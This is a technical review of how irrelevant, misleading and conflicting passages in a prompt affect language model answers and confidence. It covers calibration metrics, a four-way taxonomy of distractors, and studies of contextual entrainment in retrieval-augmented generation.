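# Irrelevant, misleading and conflicting context: four kinds of language model distractor

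## How added text enters an answer, and how confidence is measured

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token from all the text that comes before. That preceding text, called the prompt, often includes added text along with the question, such as a web page or an extract from a company's files. Some of this added text contains the answer. A distractor is text in the prompt that does not help to answer the question correctly and may change the answer or the confidence in it. (In exam design, the word instead means a wrong option in a multiple-choice question.) A distractor may be off topic, be on topic but lack the answer, suggest a wrong answer, or contradict what the model learned in training.

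### Stored knowledge and supplied text

Without added text, a model can draw only on what training left in its parameters, the numerical weights of the network. This stored knowledge is called parametric knowledge in papers. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) was an early attempt to measure it. The paper trained Google's T5 models to answer factual questions without the documents that came with them, and compared the task to a closed-book exam. An answer given without a supplied passage is now called a closed-book answer. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, accuracy rose from 23.8% for a model with 220 million parameters to 42.3% for one with 11 billion. When the larger model lacked a fact, it tended to produce a realistic-looking answer anyway.

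Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, has become the default way to give a model knowledge that its parameters lack, such as a client's files or yesterday's news, according to Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. A retriever turned the question and each chunk into vectors and picked the chunks whose vectors best matched the question's. A second model, the generator, then wrote an answer from the question joined to the retrieved text. In older systems the designer fixes in advance when to search, while in newer, "agentic" ones the model chooses during the task whether to search, what for, and how often.

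In both designs, the retriever scores passages by how well they match the query, but a passage can match well without answering it. A gold passage is one that contains or supports the correct answer. A search may return a gold passage among several useless ones, or none at all, and the generator receives the whole set.

Answers often combine retrieved text with the model's stored knowledge. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, the system that Lewis and colleagues built was right 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved document contained the answer. Stored knowledge may not account for all of those correct answers, since a document can contain clues without containing the answer. A quiz clue that the system wrote about Ernest Hemingway is a clearer example. One retrieved document strongly influenced the word "Sun", but its influence faded as the system wrote the rest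 of *The Sun Also Rises*. Once the generator had the first two words, it could complete the title from stored knowledge, without any documents.

Properly separating what a model learned in training from what it takes from the added text requires knowing its training data, which for most models only the developer knows. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) used nanochat, a family of small models whose training corpus is fully public. The study searched the corpus for the answer to each question and split the questions by whether the answer appeared there. Given a passage containing the answer, one model with 1.9 billion parameters got 74.0% of the questions right when the answer was also in the corpus and 68.0% when it was not. The gap appeared in all of the larger checkpoints tested and suggests that stored knowledge helps even when the passage contains the answer, though the two groups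 of questions may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

Added text can also lower the same model's accuracy. On Natural Questions whose answers occur in its training data, it scored 22.6% closed-book and 49.2% with an answer passage. With a single passage that lacked the answer, it scored 19.4%, lower than with no passage, so useless text can interfere with the model's use of stored knowledge. When Gu and colleagues put one such passage between the answer passage and the question, accuracy fell from 49.2% to 44.7%, and with four it fell to 37.8%. Because the model is so small, these results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current systems, but they do show that the effect exists.

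### Four signals of confidence

A confident wrong answer does more damage because a user or program is less likely to check it. Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways.

Verbal confidence is a model's estimate, in words or numbers, of the probability that its answer is correct. Kim and Kang (2026) use a typical prompt in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asking the model for its best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct. The method takes little computation and needs no access to the model's internals. It works less well in small models because the number hardly varies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are correct.

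Token probability comes from the computation itself. For an answer made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ that follow a text $x$, a common score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which keeps long answers from looking uncertain merely because they are long:

$$c_{\text{token}} = \left( \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) \right)^{1/T}$$

A related quantity is the entropy of the next-token distribution, $H = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, this kind of entropy separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the model's stated confidence does.

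The token score depends on $x$, the text in front of the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only this text, from a bare question to the full prompt that had produced the answer. The average token score rose from 0.149 to 0.732. In 8 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, the change reversed which was better calibrated, the token score or the stated number. They did not test retrieved passages, but a retrieved passage is also text in front of the answer, so it can presumably shift the token score while the answer stays the same.

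The third signal is agreement between repeated samples. The model answers the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues drew 16 answers per question in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025); if 12 of them match, agreement is 0.75. One can also compute the entropy over the distinct answers, or "semantic entropy", which first groups answers that mean the same thing. All of these measures require many runs per question. They also measure stability, which is not quite the same as knowledge, since a passage that leads the model to the same wrong name in all 16 samples produces perfect agreement.

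Abstention, finally, is binary. The model either answers or abstains, by declining or by replying that the passage does not contain the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that models given only irrelevant passages often refuse questions they could have answered correctly without them. A refusal can therefore reflect the passages as much as the model's knowledge. Zhou and colleagues also left refusals out of their confidence scores, which is reasonable but means that the averages cover only the questions the model answered.

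These signals can move in different directions. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) shows this most clearly, with a test that offered five small Qwen2.5 models one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one, and nothing for a pass. With probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$ on average, so answering beats passing when $p$ exceeds two thirds. When asked separately to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, yet they passed in 26.8% of those cases. Either the stated confidence or the decision to pass must be a poor guide to the model's chances, and the two were almost uncorrelated. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares other signals on the same answers and reports stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage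 points above token probability. A finding that a passage "raises confidence" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which signal rose.

### Scoring confidence against accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its rate of success. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the plain version: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure the departure from this ideal, one sorts $n$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence, usually ten, and computes the expected calibration error (ECE):

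$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are correct, and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence.

A model might give five answers with a confidence of 0.9, three of them correct, and five with a confidence of 0.3, two of them correct. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3 in the first group and |0.4 − 0.3| = 0.1 in the second. Each group holds half of the answers, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. If the threshold for a confident error is 0.8, the two wrong answers at 0.9 are confident errors.

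ECE uses absolute differences, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) therefore add a signed measure in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. They call it overconfidence and define it as mean confidence minus accuracy. In the example it is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, which is smaller than the ECE because the second group's underconfidence cancels part of the first group's overconfidence. Across eleven models and several sets of questions, they found that mean stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, and the models were underconfident on easy ones. By this definition, a distractor that lowers accuracy by ten points without changing stated confidence raises overconfidence by ten points.

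A different matter is whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC (the name abbreviates "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve") is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence, $c^+$, than a randomly chosen wrong one, $c^-$, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^+ = c^-)$$

A value of 0.5 means ranking no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking. The ten answers above form 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer's confidence is higher in 9 pairs, equal in 12 and lower in 4. Counting each tie as half gives (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60.

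The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. When all answers in a group share one confidence value, the score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy. In the example, the score is 0.05 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.29.

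A low ECE on its own is weak evidence that confidence is informative. Suppose the model had stated 0.5 for all ten answers. ECE would be zero, since half of them are correct, and the Brier score would improve to 0.25. But AUROC would drop to 0.5, and the stated confidence would not help pick out the errors. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared recalibrated verbal confidence with agreement between samples on 842 questions. Verbal confidence had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, mostly because it stayed near the average accuracy. Agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171.

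All of these figures also depend on the rule used to mark answers right or wrong. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that automatic grading had rejected, and found that only 62% were wrong. The others were phrased differently, matched an answer missing from the official list, or belonged to questions nobody could answer without more context. Looser rules can accept wrong answers. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of confidence in RAG systems, counts an answer as correct if it contains the reference answer anywhere, so a reply that names two candidates can pass.

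### The arithmetic test that made distraction a subject

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early study of distraction in large language models, measured only accuracy. The researchers altered 100 school arithmetic problems by adding one sentence that left the solution unchanged. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the added sentence compares the age of Claire's father twenty years ago with Jessica's age. They tested OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both from 2022 and long since replaced by far stronger systems. With step-by-step prompting, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones, and it solved every altered version in the sample for only 6 of the 100 problems. The 95% is high because the researchers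 kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off the problem's topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on topic. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised the 72.4% to 77.8%, and a majority vote over 20 samples raised it to 88.1%. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work by Jia and Liang, who misled reading-comprehension systems with added sentences in 2017.

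## Tests that separate the four kinds of passage

Shi and colleagues called all their added sentences irrelevant, whether a sentence concerned a character in the problem or somebody's shoe size. Many later studies use the word just as broadly. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) object that relevance is too broad a concept to explain distraction. In their example, a model has to complete "Greece is located on the continent of" after reading one of four sentences: "Messi is a football player", "Japan is in Asia", "Greece is in Asia", or Noam Chomsky's grammatical but meaningless "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". None of the four contains the information needed to answer correctly, so all of them are irrelevant by the usual definition. But "Greece is in Asia" gives a false answer to the question, "Japan is in Asia" gives a true fact about another country, and the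 other two have nothing to do with geography, so a model would probably not react to all four in the same way.

### The tests in order

Three questions separate the kinds, provided one asks them in this order:

1. Does the passage assert an answer to the question? If so, compare it with the model's closed-book answer. If the two are the same, the passage supports the model's answer. If they differ, the passage is conflicting. If the model had no answer, the assertion is unopposed.
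2. If the passage asserts no answer, does it offer a candidate answer (a name, date, number or other item of the type the question asks for) that a careless reader would take? If so, it is misleading.
3. If it offers none, does it share the question's subject or topic? If so, it is related. Otherwise it is off-topic.

The order of the tests matters because the properties overlap. A passage that asserts a wrong answer also contains a candidate answer and shares the question's subject, and a misleading passage usually shares the subject too. Sorting by topic first would therefore group conflicting, misleading and related passages together.

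The notation in *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) helps to decide whether a passage asserts an answer. It represents a passage as a single claim $c = \langle s_c, v_c \rangle$, where $s_c$ is the scope (the entity, time and place that the claim concerns) and $v_c$ is the value the claim gives. The question has a target scope $s$, and $v(\cdot)$ gives the true value for any scope. The claim is true if $v_c = v(s_c)$ and in scope if $s_c = s$. A passage asserts an answer only when its claim is in scope.

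Suppose the question is about California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015, which was $9. A passage that gives the wage a year later, $10, is true but out of scope. It doesn't answer the question, but it is misleading because a reader who overlooks the date will answer $10. If we change the year in the passage to 2015, the passage becomes false but in scope, and it conflicts with what a model knows if the model has the right figure.

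Wang and colleagues built such pairs for 959 multiple-choice questions and tested them on six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, counting only questions that a model answered correctly without any passage. With the same question and the same wrong value, the true but out-of-scope passage moved models to that value in 29.3% of cases, and the false passage did so in 75.4%. Models therefore responded very differently to misleading and conflicting passages, but the paired passages differ in both truth and scope, so the comparison cannot show which matters more.

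A passage can also name an answer without committing to it. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such passages. Some hedge, for example by suggesting that the builders of the Pyramids may have used a sloping embankment. Others mention a wrong answer only to deny it, for example by calling it a common misconception that students pay no tax on earnings. Both kinds count as misleading because they mention the wrong answer, even though they don't assert it.

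"Greece is in Asia" is conflicting for any model that would have answered Europe. The sentences about Messi and the green ideas are off-topic. "Japan is in Asia" names a continent but is not about Greece, and even a careless reader is unlikely to mistake Japan for Greece, so it is best classed as related. It can still do harm. Niu and colleagues found that a token becomes more probable merely because it has appeared earlier in the prompt, an effect they call contextual entrainment.

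### When was Abraham Lincoln born?

The question comes from Amiraz and colleagues, and the correct answer is February 12, 1809. The passages below are invented examples, one of each kind.

| Passage | Asserts an answer? | Offers a tempting candidate? | Shares the subject? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Abraham Lincoln was born on March 3, 1811." | Yes | | | Conflicting, for a model that answers 1809 |
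| "Thomas Lincoln and Nancy Hanks married in 1806, and their first child was born on February 10, 1807." | No | Yes | | Misleading |
| "Abraham Lincoln practised law in Springfield, Illinois, before he became president." | No | No | Yes | Related |
| "Basalt forms when lava cools quickly at the surface." | No | No | No | Off-topic |

Every statement in the misleading passage is true. Thomas and Nancy were Lincoln's parents, but their first child was his sister Sarah. A reader who recognises the parents and assumes that the child is the future president will answer 1807.

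A passage with the correct date, 1809, can have any of the three outcomes of the first test. It supports the model's answer if the model already answers 1809, conflicts with that answer if the model answers something else, and is unopposed if the model has no answer.

### Border cases

Amiraz and colleagues give an example of a distracting passage for the Lincoln question, which states that Robert Todd Lincoln, the president's eldest son, was born on August 1, 1843. They classify it as "Related Topic", a category for passages on a closely related topic that do not contain the answer. The category doesn't depend on whether a passage offers a wrong answer, but this one does: the birth date of a man called Lincoln, in a sentence that also names Abraham Lincoln. Because the passage explicitly identifies Robert as the son, mistaking his birth date for Abraham's takes more carelessness than the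 mistake about Nancy Hanks's first child. On balance, it still belongs with the misleading passages, because the surname, the event and the type of answer all match the question. Without the date ("Robert Todd Lincoln was the president's eldest son"), it would be merely related.

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) contains a similar example. Someone asks for the colour of Napoleon's horse, and the passage describes the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse. This passage is also misleading, because it gives a colour and the two horses' owners are easy to confuse.

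To settle such cases, annotators have to treat the careless reader in the second test as a fixed standard and apply it before any model is given the passage. If a passage counted as misleading only when a model answered wrongly, the claim that misleading passages mislead would be true by definition. The label would also change with the model, even though the passage stayed the same. In one example from Amiraz and colleagues, the question is when a car first had an airbag, the reference answer is "during the 1970s", and the added passage describes early patents. With that passage in the prompt next to the gold passage, Qwen-2.5-3B answered August 5, 1952, the day an inventor filed for a patent, while the larger Qwen-2.5-7B answered correctly.

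A passage is not misleading merely because it contains a candidate answer. In *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote passages at three levels for the question of where the basketball player Julius Erving was born. Baltimore is the wrong candidate in all of them.

At the lowest level, a passage about the politician C. J. Bonaparte says that he lived in Baltimore. It doesn't connect the city to Erving, so it is off-topic even though it contains the candidate answer. At the highest level, a passage recalls a memorable game Erving played in Baltimore, which is plainly misleading. Annotators might well disagree about the middle level, which joins a paragraph about Erving to an encyclopedia entry on Baltimore. Neither paragraph links him to the city, but a careless reader could take their placement together as a hint.

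Misleading and conflicting passages can also be hard to tell apart. Amiraz and colleagues show a generated passage that was meant only to deny wrong answers to the question of who started "roses are red, violets are blue". It rejects Shakespeare, Byron and Chaucer, but it also states that the earliest romantic verses comparing flowers came from medieval French poetry, particularly from Pierre de Ronsard. Llama-3.1-8B answered Ronsard, the only name the passage affirms, although the prompt also contained a passage with the reference answer, Edmund Spenser. The passage about Ronsard is conflicting if the earliest verses comparing flowers count as the start of the rhyme. On a strict reading it is misleading, because it suggests Ronsard without stating that he started the rhyme.

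A passage can "share the subject" of a question in several ways. In their instructions for generating passages, Liu and colleagues distinguish passages that mention the same entity as the question, passages that describe the same relation for other entities, and passages on the same broad theme. For the Lincoln question, these could be an account of his legal career, a sentence giving George Washington's date of birth, and a history of the presidency. Passages that share the relation are the hardest to classify, because someone else's date of birth is still the kind of answer the question asks for. Whether such a passage is related or misleading depends on how easily a reader could confuse the two people. Sharing a theme is a matter of degree, because a broad enough theme covers almost anything.

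A passage that shares only the relation with the prompt may help the model. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "The capital of France is Paris" before the unfinished sentence "The capital of Germany is", and the model's score for "Berlin" rose. They regard such a sentence as a worked example of the task. It would then not be a distractor by the definition used here, which is a reason to classify a passage's kind separately from its effect.

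### Conflict depends on the model

Whether a passage is off-topic, related or misleading depends only on the passage and the question. Whether it conflicts also depends on the model, because the test compares the passage with the model's closed-book answer. The passage that puts Lincoln's birth in 1811 conflicts with a model's answer of 1809, but agrees with the answer of a model that wrongly says 1811.

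*Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) collected closed-book answers from three models and kept the questions on which a model's answer disagreed with the accompanying document. On Natural Questions, the document conflicted with Llama2-7B's answer for 54% of questions (6,916 of 12,836) and with the larger Mixtral-8x7B's answer for 39% (4,996). At least 1,920 documents therefore conflicted with Llama2-7B's answers but not with Mixtral's.

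These models are old, but newer ones also differ in how much they know. In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) drew 200 questions from PopQA, a collection that leans towards obscure facts. Without documents, Qwen3-Next-80B answered 152 of them correctly and Gemma3-27B answered 66. On these questions, a false passage would contradict correct stored knowledge more than twice as often for Qwen as for Gemma. Qwen3-Next-80B also graded the answers, which may have inflated the gap somewhat, although a manual check of 50 grades found only one mistake.

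A passage that conflicts with the model's stored knowledge may well be true. In the study of real documents, the conflicting text was the dataset's source for the answer, so when the two disagreed, the model was usually wrong. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey, lists updated information as a common cause of such conflicts, because the world changes after training ends and the passage reports the change. A true conflicting passage helps the model answer correctly, so it is not a distractor. To study conflict as distraction, researchers therefore use false passages on questions that the model answers correctly without them.

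They choose those questions differently. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) keeps a question only if every model in the study repeatedly answers it correctly. All the models then face the same questions, and the context contradicts what each of them knows, but the questions are presumably mostly easy. Wang and colleagues instead select questions for each model separately, which keeps more questions but compares models on different sets. They also rely on a single multiple-choice response per question. A model that picks at random among the four substantive options is right a quarter of the time, so some of the correct answers must be lucky guesses, and on those questions the model has no stored knowledge for the context to contradict.

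The comparison also assumes that a model has one closed-book answer to each question. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) tested this on 600 questions by drawing three answers to each from GPT-3.5-turbo, with randomness increased to encourage variety. Of the additional answers, 25% matched the top answer exactly and another 65% were synonyms of it, so the assumption mostly held for those questions. On obscure questions, where a model may guess differently each time, it seems better to say that the model has no answer for the passage to contradict.

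Not all studies separate wrong answers from missing ones. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) counts every question that the model fails to answer correctly without the passage as a conflict, but the passage can contradict the model only if the model already has an answer.

### Conflict between passages

Passages can also contradict each other. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) distinguishes this from contradicting the model, and Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, study only disagreement among retrieved documents. In one of their examples, the question is how many countries belong to OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. One document gives 15 as of June 2018, and another gives 14 as of May 2017. Each can be correct for its date. In another example, one document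 describes the Scotch bonnet as a sea snail and another as a chilli pepper. Both are right, and they seem to conflict only because the question is ambiguous.

When two passages give different answers and the model has a closed-book answer, at least one passage conflicts with the model's stored knowledge, though the other may support it. For example, a passage that gives Lincoln's correct birth date contradicts one that says 1811, but agrees with a model that knows the date. If the model has no closed-book answer, the passages conflict only with each other. A false passage can also contradict the model's stored knowledge when it is the only passage in the prompt.

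A misleading passage that is true doesn't contradict a correct one. For example, a passage about California's minimum wage in 2016 is consistent with a correct passage about 2015, so a model that reads both carefully has nothing to reconcile.

### What studies mean by their labels

Kukreja and colleagues call the division of context into golden, counterfactual, related, irrelevant and random "now-standard". The terms are common, but their meanings vary between studies, which matters when comparing results.

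The label "counterfactual" is used for different kinds of passage. Kukreja and colleagues use it for "The capital of Germany is Munich" when the question is about the capital of Germany. This creates a conflict for any model that knows the answer is Berlin. Liu and colleagues call a passage counterfactual if it supports an answer other than the true one, so the passage can support the answer of a model that makes the same mistake. Niu and colleagues state that bananas are green on the inside and then ask about the inside of mangoes. The statement is false but says nothing about mangoes, and they point out that this is not a knowledge conflict.

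The term "distracting" is broader still. In practice, Cuconasu and colleagues apply it to the passages that a retriever ranks highest among those without the correct answer, whatever else they contain. Yeh and Li had GPT-5 sort retrieved documents and told it to label as "distracting" any that contradict the correct answer, contain misleading facts, or merely discuss something related to the question. Their "random" documents are ones retrieved for a different question from the same dataset. Gu and colleagues used a random 200-word snippet from the top-ranked document without the answer as their distractor, so it may leave out the part that matched the question.

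"Hard negative" comes from retriever training, where it means a useless passage that the retriever is likely to rank highly. Amiraz and colleagues note that this defines the passage by its effect on the ranking, not on the model that writes the answer. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, use the term for retrieved passages that lack the answer, and at one point list random sampling among the ways to obtain them. The prompt in *Lost in the Noise* (2026) is stricter, requiring a long text on the problem's topic that must not imply a different answer. In *MUDDLE* (2026), hard negatives are whole documents that plausibly resemble the relevant one.

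| Label | Study | Meaning there | Kind by the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Cuconasu and colleagues | Passages sampled from the whole collection | Off-topic |
| Random | Niu and colleagues; Kukreja and colleagues | A stray token or short string | Off-topic |
| Random | Yeh and Li | Documents retrieved for another question | Usually off-topic |
| Irrelevant | Liu and colleagues; Niu and colleagues; Kukreja and colleagues | Text from an unrelated domain | Off-topic |
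| Irrelevant | Wu and colleagues | Text that supports no answer | Off-topic, related or misleading |
| Irrelevant | Amiraz and colleagues | Text that does not give the correct answer | Any of the four |
| Unrelated | Wu and colleagues | Text about another subject, with a candidate answer | Off-topic |
| Relevant | Cuconasu and colleagues; Yeh and Li | Text that contains or supports the correct answer | None: gold passage |
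| Relevant | Wu and colleagues | Text that yields an exact answer, right or wrong | Supporting, conflicting or unopposed |
| Relevant | Liu and colleagues | Text on the topic that is not enough to answer | Related, sometimes misleading |
| Related | Niu and colleagues; Kukreja and colleagues | The same relation for another entity | Related or misleading |
| Related | Wu and colleagues | Text that ties the subject to a wrong candidate | Misleading |
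| Distracting | Cuconasu and colleagues | Top-ranked text without the correct answer | Related, misleading or conflicting |
| Distracting | Yeh and Li | Contradictory, misleading or merely related text | Related, misleading or conflicting |
| Hard negative | Jin and colleagues | Retrieved or sampled text without the answer | Any of the four |
| Hard negative | *Lost in the Noise* | Text on the topic that implies no other answer | Related |
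| Hard negative | *MUDDLE* | Plausible look-alike documents | Related or misleading |
| Counterfactual | Kukreja and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Text that gives a wrong answer to the question | Conflicting, if the model's own answer differs |
| Counterfactual | Niu and colleagues | A false statement about another entity | Related or misleading |

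## Off-topic passages

An off-topic passage, such as a sentence about basalt in a prompt that asks when Lincoln was born, has no bearing on the question, but it can still change what the model writes. Words in the passage become slightly more probable, but this seldom changes the answer. An assistant model may also decline a question it would have answered correctly without the passage, and this prevents far more correct answers than the change in word probabilities does.

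### Contextual entrainment

Niu and colleagues measured the rise in probability, which they named contextual entrainment, on simple facts such as the capital of a country or the colour of a fruit. They put a short context in front of a question and compared the probabilities of particular next tokens with and without it. For the question of what colour mangoes are on the inside, the four settings look like this:

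- Related: a fact of the same type about something else ("On the inside, bananas are white").
- Irrelevant: a fact of a different type ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa").
- Random: a single unconnected token ("Promotion").
- Counterfactual: a false version of the related fact ("On the inside, bananas are green").

Only the irrelevant and random contexts are off-topic. In each setting, the researchers tracked the correct token ("orange") and the one the context introduced, such as "Ottawa" or "Promotion".

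The introduced token became more probable in all five models tested (GPT-2 XL and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters), often by a factor of 10 to 100. "Promotion" has no connection with mangoes, so its presence in the prompt must be enough to make it more probable. Entrainment doesn't require the words before the token to recur, unlike the better-known copying of sequences, in which a model that has read "A B" continues a later "A" with "B".

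For Llama-3.1-8B, the average probabilities were as follows.

| Context | Correct token, without → with context | Introduced token, without → with context |
|---|---|---|
| Related | 39% → 47% | 0.48% → 3% |
| Irrelevant | 38% → 35% | 0.008% → 0.25% |
| Random | 38% → 34% | 0.034% → 0.35% |

With off-topic contexts, the introduced token became 10 to 30 times as probable, but it started so low that it ended at about a hundredth of the correct token's probability. The arithmetic is clearer in logits, the raw scores that a model computes for all tokens before converting them into probabilities. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

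$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = e^{\ell_a - \ell_b}$$

An irrelevant context raised the introduced token's average logit from 3.05 to 7.96 and lowered the correct token's from 16.68 to 15.45. This narrowed the gap from 13.63 to 7.49, so at these averages the correct token went from about 830,000 times as probable as the introduced one to about 1,800 times. The ratio of the average probabilities in the table is only about 140, because a few prompts with unusually large rises dominate an average of probabilities. If entrainment ever changes the answer, it presumably does so in prompts like those, or in prompts where the correct token's lead was small to begin with.

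An unrelated fact can even help. When a model was asked which language people speak in a country, an irrelevant context raised the correct token's probability from 23% to 56%. Niu and colleagues give a likely reason in a related example. Without context, Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". After a sentence about Russia and Russian, the top continuations shifted to "Spanish". A plain fact on any subject may likewise make it clear that the prompt calls for a fact.

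Counterfactual contexts had a stronger effect than true ones. "Japan is in Africa" raised the score of "Africa" as an answer about Greece by more than "Japan is in Asia" raised the score of "Asia". So although entrainment can occur without meaningful context, the meaning of the context affects its size. Niu and colleagues see this as a misinformation risk, though none of their false statements is about the country or fruit in the question.

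The effect of model size on entrainment is less clear. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Putting a random token in the prompt raised its logit by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. Irrelevant sentences showed a weaker trend in the same direction. For false answers to the question, the gain fell from 9.69 to 2.30. A second family, Pythia, showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at repeating patterns in the prompt, which increases the gain for random tokens, and also better at discounting claims that conflict with what they learned in training, which reduces the gain for false answers. Both families are old, and a gain of 1.97 logits multiplies a token's odds by only about seven, so these results are no reason to expect that large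 current models often answer with stray words.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested 26 models from seven families and scored whole sentences instead of single tokens. Including a sentence in the prompt raised its probability as a reply, even when it was false. In the four families where they compared sizes, the effect was smaller in larger models. Most of their contexts were on the question's topic. The closest to off-topic was a set of survey opinions, such as a remark about immigrant neighbours before a question about the importance of family. They did not test random tokens, for which *Better and Worse with Scale* found that the effect grew most clearly with model size, so the two studies do not really contradict each other.

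### Switching off the entrainment heads

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them, 32 in each of 32 layers. To find the heads behind entrainment, Niu and colleagues gave each head a switch that multiplies the head's output by one or zero. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the correct and the introduced token while turning off as few heads as possible. They trained a separate set of switches for each type of fact and tested it on facts not used in training.

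For capital cities, the procedure selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. One example prompt contains the claim that the capital of Germany is Moscow, followed by a question about the capital of Nigeria. Berlin and Moscow were the second and fourth most probable tokens, and turning off the 36 heads dropped them to 53rd and 68th. Across the test questions on capitals, the introduced token's average rank was 1,757 without any context, 38 with it, and 1,290 with the context but the heads off. The correct token ranked first throughout, which is further evidence that entrainment is usually far from changing the answer.

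Other types of fact needed between 30 heads (2.9%) and 110 (10.7%), and the sets differed. The selected heads also varied within one type of fact. Five further runs on capitals chose between 60 and 96 heads, and any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of the heads that either had chosen. Chance would give 3% to 5%, but the incomplete overlap suggests that several groups of heads can perform the same function. Liu and Chu later identified a set of heads shared across types of fact by keeping those that at least 8 of 16 separate searches had selected. Switching off this set, 2% to 4% of all heads, reduced entrainment without hurting the model's performance.

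The side effects in Niu and colleagues' experiment were mostly small. With the heads for capitals turned off, Llama-3.1-8B lost at most about three percentage points on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation when an answer counted as correct if it was among the top three tokens. Results on other facts varied more. When only the most probable token counted, accuracy on the countries of landmarks fell from 72.0% to 54.5%. The researchers consider that measure unstable because some questions have several good answers, and they do not propose the method as a repair, but a drop this large is a reason for caution before anyone uses it as one.

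### The turn to abstention

Entrainment only shifts probabilities among possible answers. The effect is larger when the model stops trying to answer, which Zhou and colleagues had already observed with irrelevant passages. Yeh and Li provide the most detailed measurements. They tested Gemma3-27B, Llama4-17B and Qwen3-Next-80B on 200 questions each from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. For each model, they classed a question as easy if the model answered it correctly without a document and hard if it did not.

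In the main experiment, each prompt contained one document or none. For each question, the retriever took the top 20 documents from a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. The document in the prompt was relevant (a gold passage), distracting, or random (taken from the results for a different question). For Gemma and Llama, Yeh and Li compared the base version, trained only to continue text, with the instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions.

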